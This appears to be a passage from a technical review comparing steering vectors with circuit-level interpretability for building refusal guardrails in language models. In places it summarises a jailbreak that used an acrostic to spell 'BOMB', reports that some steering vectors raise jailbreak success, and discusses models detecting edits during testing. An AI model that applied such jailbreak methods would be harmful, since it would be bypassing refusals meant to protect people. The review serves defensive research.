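They computed $m$ at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope measures how strongly the vector steers the model on that question. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the intended answer less likely.

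In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. An average can hide this. If 60 questions have a slope of 2 and 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, and the vector appears to work.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Llama 2 7B was easier to steer on corrigibility when the positive answer was B, and on a self-awareness dataset when it was A. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the examples, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will respond equally to the vector in both versions of a question. In many datasets, the letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" left much of the variation unexplained.

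Changing the prompts used to extract the vectors did not fix the problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that every type of prompt produced vectors with a positive average effect, yet between 29% and 43% of samples moved in the opposite direction. In the six datasets hardest to steer, about half did. A safeguard with similar results would improve the average answer but make many individual answers worse.

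### Why agreement between pairs might predict success

In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for signs in the hidden states that steering would be unreliable. He tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-answer questions and found that steering was more reliable when the differences within the contrast pairs pointed in similar directions.

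There is a simple geometric reason to expect this. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the positive and negative hidden states of pair $i$, rescaled to length 1, and let $v$ be the average of the $N$ differences. The average cosine similarity between the differences and $v$ is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{v \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \lVert v \rVert$$

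So the length of $v$ measures how well the pairs agree. It is 1 if they all point the same way, and small if they point in many directions and largely cancel.

Suppose three pairs have differences (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their average is about (0.73, 0), and their cosine similarities with it are 1, 0.6 and 0.6. Adding this vector moves every negative state some way towards its positive counterpart. If the last difference were (−0.6, −0.8) instead, the average would shrink to about (0.33, 0), and its cosine similarity with that difference would be −0.6. Adding the vector would then move the state for that question away from the positive answer. It would still move the other two states towards their positive counterparts, so the average effect may look acceptable.

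Braun found that the separation between positive and negative examples along the steering direction is another useful sign of how reliably steering will work. A common measure of this separation, $d'$, is the distance between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 4 apart and the spread is 1, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the spread is 4 instead, $d'$ is 1 and many negative examples score higher than some positive ones. A fixed shift will then be too small for some states and unnecessary for others.

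He concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. A dataset might also mix several behaviours under one name, as Tan and colleagues suggest, and each could have its own direction. Rewording the prompts may not help much in either case. Braun compared vectors made from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but performed similarly, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

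A developer can compute both measures from the contrast pairs before the model generates any text. Low agreement is a good reason to collect different examples or abandon the vector. High agreement is weaker evidence of success, because a confound such as length can also produce it. The measures also can't identify which new prompts the vector will move the wrong way, because a user's prompt doesn't come with a contrast pair.

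### How gain and damage grow with the size of an edit

Even an edit that works reliably may damage other abilities. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives how the benefit and the damage should grow with the steering coefficient $r$.

They define alignment $B$ as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it lies between −1 and 1. They assume that steering shifts the final hidden state in a direction that separates aligned from misaligned answers. Each increase in $r$ then multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least a constant factor, which gives

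$$B(r) \geq \tanh\left(kr + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\right)$$

Here $B_0$ is the alignment of the unedited model, and $k$ depends on the model and on how clearly the direction separates the answers. If $B_0$ is −0.5 and $k$ is 1, the bound rises to 0.42 at $r = 1$, 0.90 at $r = 2$ and 0.99 at $r = 3$. The bound rises roughly linearly at first and then flattens.

Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Wolf and colleagues assume that the edit randomly favours right or wrong answers to such questions, with equal probability. They then prove an upper limit on helpfulness that falls with $r^2$ when $r$ is small.

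A simplified example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the unedited model gives the right answer with log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%. An edit of size $r$ adds $r$ to the log-odds on half the questions and subtracts $r$ on the other half. The average probability falls by 1.0 point at $r = 0.5$, by 3.9 points at $r = 1$ and by 14.0 points at $r = 2$. The gains nearly cancel the losses when the edit is small, but the losses outgrow the gains as $r$ increases, and doubling $r$ roughly quadruples the drop in average probability.

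If the gain in alignment is $4r$ and the loss of helpfulness is $r^2$, in units that the developer values equally, the net benefit is $4r - r^2$. It peaks at $r = 2$, where the gain is 8, the loss is 4, and the net benefit is 4. At $r = 4$, the gain and the loss are both 16, so the net benefit is zero.

These simple formulas fail for large edits. Alignment can't exceed 1, so the gain stops growing. On a multiple-choice exam, accuracy eventually settles near chance, so the loss stops growing too. The proofs also assume that the final hidden state shifts in proportion to $r$, which Wolf and colleagues observed only when $r$ was not too large. They argue that a large enough edit can guarantee an aligned answer if the assumptions continue to hold. In Hao and colleagues' tests, the target behaviour became less common again beyond coefficients of 2 and 6, and the models produced gibberish beyond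 about 10. Hewitt's learned vectors depart even further from a steadily growing effect, producing a different behaviour at each of four strengths.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on helpfulness, so small edits could also reduce helpfulness faster than the limit suggests. If an edit consistently favours wrong answers, the gains and losses no longer cancel, and the damage can grow in proportion to $r$ from the start. A refusal vector could do this on ordinary questions, because a refusal is never the correct answer to them.

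The case for small edits therefore rests largely on experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B and its chat version towards or away from harmful and racist answers, and tested them on three MMLU subjects. At $r = 2.5$, the measured behaviour had changed sign in every case, while the loss of accuracy was still moderate. The curves had roughly the predicted shapes, but the alignment curves fitted the data only with constants between 0.5 and 3, while estimates taken directly from the hidden states were 0.1 to 0.4. So a developer can't use the formula to calculate a safe strength and has to measure the effects on both behaviour and accuracy.

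The quality of the vector matters as well as its size. Hao and colleagues compared vectors made from different numbers of example pairs, all with a coefficient of 2. With one pair, the MMLU score fell by 30.7% in Llama 3 8B and by 60.0% in the 70B model. With 89 pairs, the 8B model scored 3.7% above its unedited level, while the 70B model was still 8.4% below. Averaging over more pairs cancels the quirks of individual examples, which probably disturb the model without promoting the behaviour. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage better. The coherence ratings support this conclusion, but the 70B model did worse than the 8B model in both of these MMLU comparisons.

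### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A general benchmark can miss damage close to the behaviour that the developer wanted to change. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) introduced *PatchBench* to test for this damage. They started with 15,314 harmful prompts and, for each of eight open-weight models, selected 50 that had produced clearly harmful answers. A prompt that the model already refuses can't show whether an edit fixes anything.

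For each prompt, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its harmful words. If the original asked how to build a bomb, one neighbour might ask how to build a birdhouse and another might ask how bomb disposal teams train. After a good edit, the edited model should refuse the original and its variants but still answer the neighbours.

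The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. AdaSteer estimates how harmful a prompt is from its hidden states and adjusts the strength of the edit accordingly.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
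| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

CAST, the gated method, lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but it lowered the answer rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by 26.3 points. In Gemma 3 4B, the drops were 0.52 and 22.0 points. Unlike in the earlier mathematics test, CAST's gate let exam questions through, but it often failed on the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

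The opposite also happened in Mistral 7B, where AlphaSteer lowered the share of harmless neighbours answered by only 3.4 points but the MMLU score by 10.3 points. So testing on harmless neighbours can't replace a general exam such as MMLU either.

The types of error also differed. In Llama, the harmless requests that AlphaSteer wrongly refused were mostly those structured like a harmful request, and it seldom reacted to harmful words alone. In Gemma, CAST had more trouble with harmful words. A developer could use these patterns to choose which harmless examples to add when refitting the gate.

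These neighbours are deliberately difficult, so CAST would probably refuse far fewer than 29% of ordinary harmless prompts. But the score measures only whether the model refused, so a garbled answer to a harmless question counts as a success. Canesse and colleagues detected refusals with a classifier, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92.6% of 202 responses. It missed refusals more often than it mislabelled other responses as refusals, so the true rate of over-refusal may be slightly higher than the table suggests.

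### How steering disturbs attention

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues identified one way edits damage reasoning. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which determine which tokens to draw information from. Each head computes a query vector $q$ for the current token and a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$ it can attend to. The score for token $j$ is $q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the query. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

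Luo and colleagues studied edits that add a steering vector to the queries rather than to the residual stream. Adding $\lambda v$ to the query changes the score for token $j$ by

$$\frac{\lambda\, v \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A steering vector changes the shares of attention only if it changes some keys' scores more than others. Suppose one token the model needs has a score of 3, and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. The needed token gets about 67% of the attention. If the edit raises each of the other ten scores by 1.5, the needed token's share drops to 31%.

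Real attention is similarly concentrated. On reasoning and instruction tasks averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and more so at higher strengths. In one math problem, the steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the problem included it.

The simplest remedy, removing every part of the vector that changes attention, would also remove the vector's effect on behaviour, because an edit to the queries works only through attention. In the experiments, removing the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

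Luo and colleagues therefore developed SKOP, a more selective method. They run the unedited model on ordinary tasks and record which tokens receive most of each head's attention. They then compute the differences between these tokens' keys and the remaining tokens' keys, and remove the main directions of these differences from the steering vector. For example, if the steering vector is (2, 1) and the key differences all lie along (0, 1), the corrected vector is (2, 0). The corrected vector no longer shifts attention between the two groups of tokens, but it can still do so within each group. SKOP makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where the edit would disturb attention most.

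The table compares SKOP with the uncorrected query edit in Llama 3.1 8B. IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions. The last three columns average over edits for truthfulness and three other behaviours, as in the comparison of other edits described earlier.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 26.2 |
| Query edit | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 11.5 |
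| Query edit with SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 25.0 |

SKOP kept almost all of the improvement in truthfulness and prevented most of the damage, although GSM8K accuracy was still 8.6 points below the unedited model's. In a test with long prompts, where the model had to retrieve planted facts from 16,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 97.8% without an edit, 72.6% with the query edit and 88.2% with SKOP. That test used one model, steered toward a single formatting instruction.

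The results are good evidence that disturbed attention causes much of the damage from query edits. They are harder to apply to contrastive activation addition, which changes the residual stream and therefore alters the queries, the keys, the information that attention copies and the input to the feed-forward networks all at once. Luo and colleagues leave this case to future work, so it is unclear how much of the damage to Llama 2 and newer models described earlier comes from attention. They also chose edit strengths without limiting side effects, so a developer who used weaker edits would have less damage to repair.

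### Weakened refusals and edits that models notice

*Steering Externalities* (2026) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) both report that some vectors built for harmless purposes can weaken a model's refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured changes in jailbreak success from a 50% decrease to a 57% increase, depending on the behaviour they steered. A developer who adds a vector for tone or personality should therefore repeat the refusal tests with the vector in place. Anyone who controls the model's weights can remove the edit, so it offers little protection once someone else is running the model.

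Testing becomes harder still if a model can notice an edit. In October 2025, Anthropic reported experiments in which researchers added the vector for a concept to Claude's hidden states and asked Claude whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials. Even so, if a model gives more cautious answers after an edit, the vector may have made it more cautious, or the model may have detected something odd and responded to that.

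The random-vector baseline described earlier helps to separate these explanations. Vectors for unrelated concepts are a stricter comparison, since the model might detect those too. Asking the model whether it detected the edit isn't enough, because the edit could influence the answer. A "no" also provides little information, since the detection rate is about one in five under the best conditions.

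## Fast edits and circuit-level explanation

A test can show that an edited model refuses to explain how to build a birdhouse, but not why. To find out, researchers have to trace how the model computes the refusal, which takes far longer than extracting a direction. A developer who chooses steering for its speed therefore gives up some understanding. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on whether the developer needs to build the edit quickly, run it quickly, or respond quickly to a new failure.

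### Building an edit

A mean difference is quick to compute because it needs only forward passes, in which the model processes text as it does in normal use. Fine-tuning also needs backward passes, which calculate how each weight should change and take extra time and memory. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two graphics processors. Computing their vectors took less than five minutes on one, or at most about a quarter of the processor time. The saving is small because both methods finish in minutes.

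CAST takes longer because it also needs a gate. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments can be repeated within an hour, most of it spent on the grid search for the gate's settings. Extraction time grows in proportion to the number of examples, but the gate's performance soon levels off, so a developer gains little by collecting many thousands. The hour doesn't include choosing the strength and layers of the refusal vector, which they did by hand.

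Circuit tracing requires much more computation at the start, because researchers must first train a dictionary of features to stand in for parts of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B version, which is 160 days on one processor or two and a half days on 64. The 9B figure is tens of thousands of times longer than extracting a vector takes, but the dictionary can help to explain any behaviour of the model, while a vector covers only one.

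### Running an edit

The cost of an edit while the model runs is easy to estimate. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, so Llama 3.1 8B performs about 16 billion operations per token. Scaling a steering vector and adding it to one hidden state takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, and

$$\frac{8{,}192}{16{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

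The table applies the same calculation to other methods.

| Step, for one token | Operations | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Add a scaled vector at one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Compare the state with a condition vector at one layer | about 16,000 | 0.0001% |
| Add a scaled vector at all 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.0016% |
| Multiply by a full matrix at one layer, as in AlphaSteer | 34 million | 0.2% |
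| Run the model twice more, as for contrast vectors | 32 billion | 200% |

Running time depends on memory access as well as the number of operations, because when a model writes a single answer, the processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Fetching the vector adds little to that time. At two bytes per number, the weights take up 16 gigabytes and the vector about 8 kilobytes, again a ratio of two million to one.

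The software that applies the edit can add more delay than the arithmetic. Developers usually make the edit with a hook, a piece of code that interrupts the model at a chosen layer. Serving programs such as vLLM are fast partly because they run an optimised sequence of steps without interruption, so a hook can slow them down. Servers also process several users' prompts together, so a gated edit needs extra code to steer only the flagged prompts. *GAVEL* and ARGUS both do more than add a vector and caused only the small delays described earlier, but neither measurement came from a busy commercial server.

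*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the overhead that hooks and gates add to every request as a reason to put the edit into the weights. For simple vectors, the added computation is too small to lend that argument much support. The stronger reason is probably that developers can then use standard serving software without having to modify it and maintain the modified version.

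### Responding to a new failure

If users discovered a new jailbreak, a developer could write contrast pairs, extract a vector and install it on the same day, then withdraw it at any time by setting the coefficient to zero. Testing the edit would take most of the time. To be about 95% confident that the edit makes the model wrongly refuse fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary prompts, the developer would need to test about 3,000 of them without seeing a false refusal. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%.

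The test prompts also need checking. Lee and colleagues checked every item in their test sets by hand. One set had 500 prompts in each of six categories, so at ten seconds per prompt, checking it would have taken more than eight hours, far longer than computing the vectors. A fine-tuned model or a new text filter would need similar tests, so fast extraction shortens only the first part of the response.

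### How researchers trace a circuit

In March 2025, Anthropic published Ameisen and colleagues' description of the method alongside *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas. The output is the same in both cases, so the researchers had to examine the model's internal computation to tell them apart.

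**Replacing parts of the model.** Single neurons are poor units of explanation because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of features that imitates the model's feed-forward networks. A sparse autoencoder describes what a hidden state contains, whereas a transcoder imitates what part of the model does with it. If $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, the activations of that layer's features are

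$$a_l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_l\, x_l)$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to the feed-forward output of its own layer and of every later one, so the imitation of the output at layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} D_{k \to l}\, a_k$$

The matrices $W$ and $D$ are learned. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises active features, so that few are active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

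**Computing influences.** The imitation is imperfect, so for the prompt under study the researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes". They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values from the original run. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, and the influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ becomes a simple product:

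$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It then contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the "Austin" feature's input. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input is 4.5. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "attribution graph" for the network of features, input tokens, error nodes and possible next words, together with the influences between them.

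**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the signs of the influences and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" supplies two-thirds of the input to "Austin". If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", its influence along this path is $0.6 \times 0.67 = 0.4$. With all the rescaled influences in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

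$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The default pruning settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Heavier pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered a completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. A researcher then works out what the remaining features respond to and groups similar ones by hand.

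The graph describes the substitute model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested these by editing features in the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model takes the intermediate step, although they found that it also uses a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

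These tests are a form of steering, since the researchers change hidden states along the features' directions. In an ordinary steering test, researchers check only the output. Here they also check the graph's predictions about which other features should change and which should not, so they have more chances to catch a mistaken explanation. Some of these additional checks are weak, however, because Lindsey and colleagues' procedure guarantees some of the predicted changes in features before the last edited layer. They point this out themselves, and therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

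Circuit researchers also use contrast pairs. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it can't show when the model answers because a feature is suppressed. To find such features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, which are active by default. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), activating the "known answer" features made the model claim quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

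### How much a circuit explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimates that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If an attempt takes three hours whether or not it succeeds, each satisfying explanation takes twelve hours on average, and fifty of them would take one person 15 working weeks. This is too slow to do for every request to a busy chatbot.

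Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later reported that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind had replicated and extended the circuit-tracing work. Such tools make graphs easier to produce, but someone still has to interpret them.

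The unexplained remainder matters particularly for guardrails. Without the error nodes, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. However, the errors can be much worse on the kind of unusual text that many jailbreaks use. For example, when a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

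The method also doesn't explain attention patterns, because it holds them fixed. Given a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model answered "B", the letter beside 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show why the model attended to B instead of A or C. This gap matters for studying contrastive activation addition, whose vectors come from questions with lettered answers. Such a graph would also miss the disturbed attention that Luo and colleagues linked to poor reasoning after steering.

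Even when features are available, they may not match the concepts a developer cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. A general concept such as refusal may similarly be spread across many narrow features, and a researcher would then have to decide which ones belong together.

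The graphs predict the effects of edits reasonably well over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. When they made the same changes to the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

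### The top-down case against circuits

Zou and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety research should not depend on circuits. They call their approach top-down because it starts from patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, whereas bottom-up circuit research starts from components and the connections between them. They take the distinction from cognitive neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between neurons and another through the activity of populations of neurons. In their view, the school that focuses on connections has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones.

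They also appeal to the physicist P. W. Anderson's argument that complex phenomena need explanations at their own level. For example, an engineer can design a thermostat without tracking the molecules in a room. But the engineer relies on well-tested laws that relate heat to temperature across a wide range of conditions, and nobody has found comparable laws for steering vectors. The analogy therefore shows that control is possible without knowing the detailed mechanism, but not that steering has achieved it.

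Their practical objection is that identifying a circuit takes considerable manual effort. The newer methods have automated much of the search, but researchers still spend hours reading for each prompt, so the objection still applies.

Zou and colleagues also argue that a neural network probably can't be fully explained by circuits, even in principle. They cite studies of ResNets, image-recognition networks that, like transformers, add each layer's contribution to a running sum. ResNets keep working surprisingly well when researchers remove entire layers, and later studies found similar behaviour in language models. For example, if 30 layers each add 1 to a refusal score, removing one lowers the score only from 30 to 29. If each layer needed the previous layer's result, removing one would disrupt all the layers after it. They conclude that this gradual refinement is incompatible with a purely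 circuit-based account.

This argument counts against a single chain of essential parts, but circuits can also have parallel paths, as those found by Ameisen and colleagues often do. Their transcoder can also represent repeated amplification. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced it to features at layer 1. The simpler graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that its steps differ from the original model's. Zou and colleagues therefore seem right that gradual refinement is difficult for circuit research, but wrong that it rules out useful circuits.

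A stronger objection to circuits in 2025 was that each graph applies to a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues hope eventually to find connections that hold for all prompts, but most candidates are hard to interpret. Many features have strong connections but are never active together, so those connections have no effect. There are some successes, including one relevant to guardrails. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "harmful requests" features receive input from features for specific categories of harm.

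Fast edits and circuit-level explanation overlap because both deal with directions in the space of activations. Zou and colleagues study such directions, and the original definition of a circuit, which Ameisen and colleagues cite, uses directions as the nodes. Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer also needs to know what connects those directions.

### Does speed cost depth?

One argument for circuit-level explanation is that developers can't predict where an edit will fail unless they know how the model produces the behaviour. A direction lets them change the behaviour but doesn't explain how the model produces it, so a guardrail built on a direction has to rely on testing.

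The first step is hard to dispute, since a vector can work without being the model's own representation of a concept. The second goes too far as stated, because Braun's measures of agreement and separation give some warning of unreliable steering without any knowledge of the mechanism. But these measures apply to a whole set of examples, and a developer also needs to know which kinds of prompt are risky.

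A circuit can help a developer decide what to test after an edit. Suppose a developer wants a model to say "I don't know" less often and weakens its "can't answer" features. Tests on general trivia might show only an improvement. But in the circuit behind the Michael Batkin answer, those features keep the model from inventing facts about unfamiliar people, so weakening them could cause it to do so. Anthropic reports that the same mistake can happen without any edit, when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The developer should therefore include such names in the tests.

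A jailbreak that Anthropic studied suggests a similar weakness in gates. Researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and act on the result. The model spelled out "BOMB" and began to give instructions. Features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence, and it refused only when it started a new one. A gate that reads only the prompt could easily miss this attack, because the dangerous word first appears in the answer. A monitor that also reads hidden states during the answer would have a better chance of catching it.

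However, these are only ideas to test. Even for a simple sum like 36 + 59, knowing the mechanism doesn't fully predict the effect of an edit. Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the answer along one path and works out its last digit along another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. That fits the explanation, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Researchers are even less likely to fully predict edits to refusal, where the features are much harder to label.

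The conclusion about testing therefore also holds for guardrails based on circuits, as it does for prompting and fine-tuning, neither of which gives the developer a mechanism. A circuit can, however, suggest which tests to run. Understanding a circuit doesn't have to slow the model down, because researchers can study it in advance and use what they learn to design an edit that runs as fast as any other.

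### Choosing where to edit

Lindsey and colleagues' work on poetry shows how tracing a circuit can help researchers decide where to make an edit. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

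They then suppressed those features and activated one for "green", trying the edit at one token at a time. The edit changed the final word only when made at the line break. Contrastive activation addition instead adds its vector at every token after the prompt. If other behaviours also depend on one moment of planning, most of those additions may be unnecessary, and some may do harm. The result also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the best directions usually come from hidden states just before an answer begins.

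Developers can't yet rely on this for safeguards. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the dictionary lacked the right features or because the model didn't always plan. A refusal may also have no single planning point, especially if a request becomes harmful halfway through an answer.

Edits at several layers can add up to a large shift even when each coefficient is small. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding a feature's vector at every layer risks counting its effect more than once, because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward. If nothing cancels them, adding a vector with a coefficient of 0.5 at each of 32 layers shifts the residual stream by 16 times the vector by the end.

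### Restricting a weight edit to a circuit

In February 2026, Kasliwal and colleagues tried to combine circuit analysis with a fast safeguard. Their method, C-Δθ, looks for the parts of a model that matter for refusal and then edits only those parts' weights. The edit happens once, so the model runs at its normal speed.

To find the relevant parts, they run the model twice on each harmful prompt, followed once by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. They then estimate how much each channel in the feed-forward outputs contributes to the difference in the model's predictions. In simplified form, if a channel has the value $z_r$ in the refusal run and $z_c$ in the compliant run, its score is

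$$(z_c - z_r)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial z}\big(z_r + t\,(z_c - z_r)\big)\,dt$$

where $M$ measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the refusal run. The integral adds up the effect of changing the channel gradually. Using only the gradient at the start wouldn't work, because $M$ is zero there and at its lowest point. If $M = z^2$ and $z$ goes from 0 to 1, for example, the gradient at the start is 0, but the integral gives 1, the full change.

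They average the sizes of these scores over many prompts and keep the top 15% or 20% of channels. The output matrices of the feed-forward networks hold just under a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, so a fifth of them comes to less than 5% of the whole model. They then fine-tune two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, allowing only the selected weights to change. The final weights are

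$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ for those of the refusing and complying copies. This is contrastive steering applied to weights instead of hidden states, with $\alpha$ as the coefficient.

The table shows the results for requests about crime. Each pair gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

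| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 42.2 / 1.2 | 34.8 / 0.4 |
| Steering vector on every prompt | 84.6 / 25.0 | 90.2 / 68.0 |
| CAST | 81.8 / 1.8 | 78.4 / 19.4 |
| Weight edit without circuit selection | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 |
| Weight edit to the lowest-scoring channels | 65.0 / 1.2 | 79.8 / 2.8 |
| C-Δθ | 83.6 / 2.6 | 90.8 / 2.8 |

C-Δθ did much better than steering every prompt. In Llama, it also wrongly refused far fewer harmless prompts than the weight edit without circuit selection, although CAST did about as well without changing any weights. In Gemma, C-Δθ was clearly better than CAST. The comparison may favour C-Δθ, because Kasliwal and colleagues limited refusals of harmless prompts when they chose its strength. By contrast, they describe tuning the methods to refuse harmful prompts at a similar rate and only recording refusals of harmless ones afterwards.

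They credit channel selection for the improvement, but the evidence is mixed. For sexual content, Llama refused about 64% of harmful prompts with either weight edit, and the edit without circuit selection led it to refuse fewer harmless prompts, 3.8% compared with 7.2%. The test that edited the lowest-scoring channels instead raises a larger doubt. Averaged over five categories, Llama refused 20 percentage points more harmful prompts with C-Δθ than with this version, but Gemma refused less than 4 points more. Training can apparently teach Gemma to refuse through channels that had little to do with refusal before. The test also used strengths chosen for the high-scoring channels, so a strength chosen for the low-scoring ones might have narrowed the gap in Llama.

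The selected channels in Llama lie mostly in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on how the model first represents a request and how it settles on an output. But Ameisen and colleagues found that early layers have many features tied to particular input words, and late layers have many that promote particular output words. Since the two runs differ in their opening words, some of the selected channels may instead simply process phrases such as "I'm sorry".

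The edit is also less specific than its training categories suggest. The channels selected in Llama for different kinds of harm had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.571 (the number of shared channels divided by the total number in either set). For sets of equal size, they share about 73% of their channels, compared with 20% for random selections of this size. Consistent with this overlap, training Llama to refuse requests about crime raised its refusals of a separate set of legal prompts from 65% to 100%, and of health prompts from 50% to 90%. That may suit a general safeguard, but not a health company that wants its chatbot to refuse requests about crime and still discuss medicine.

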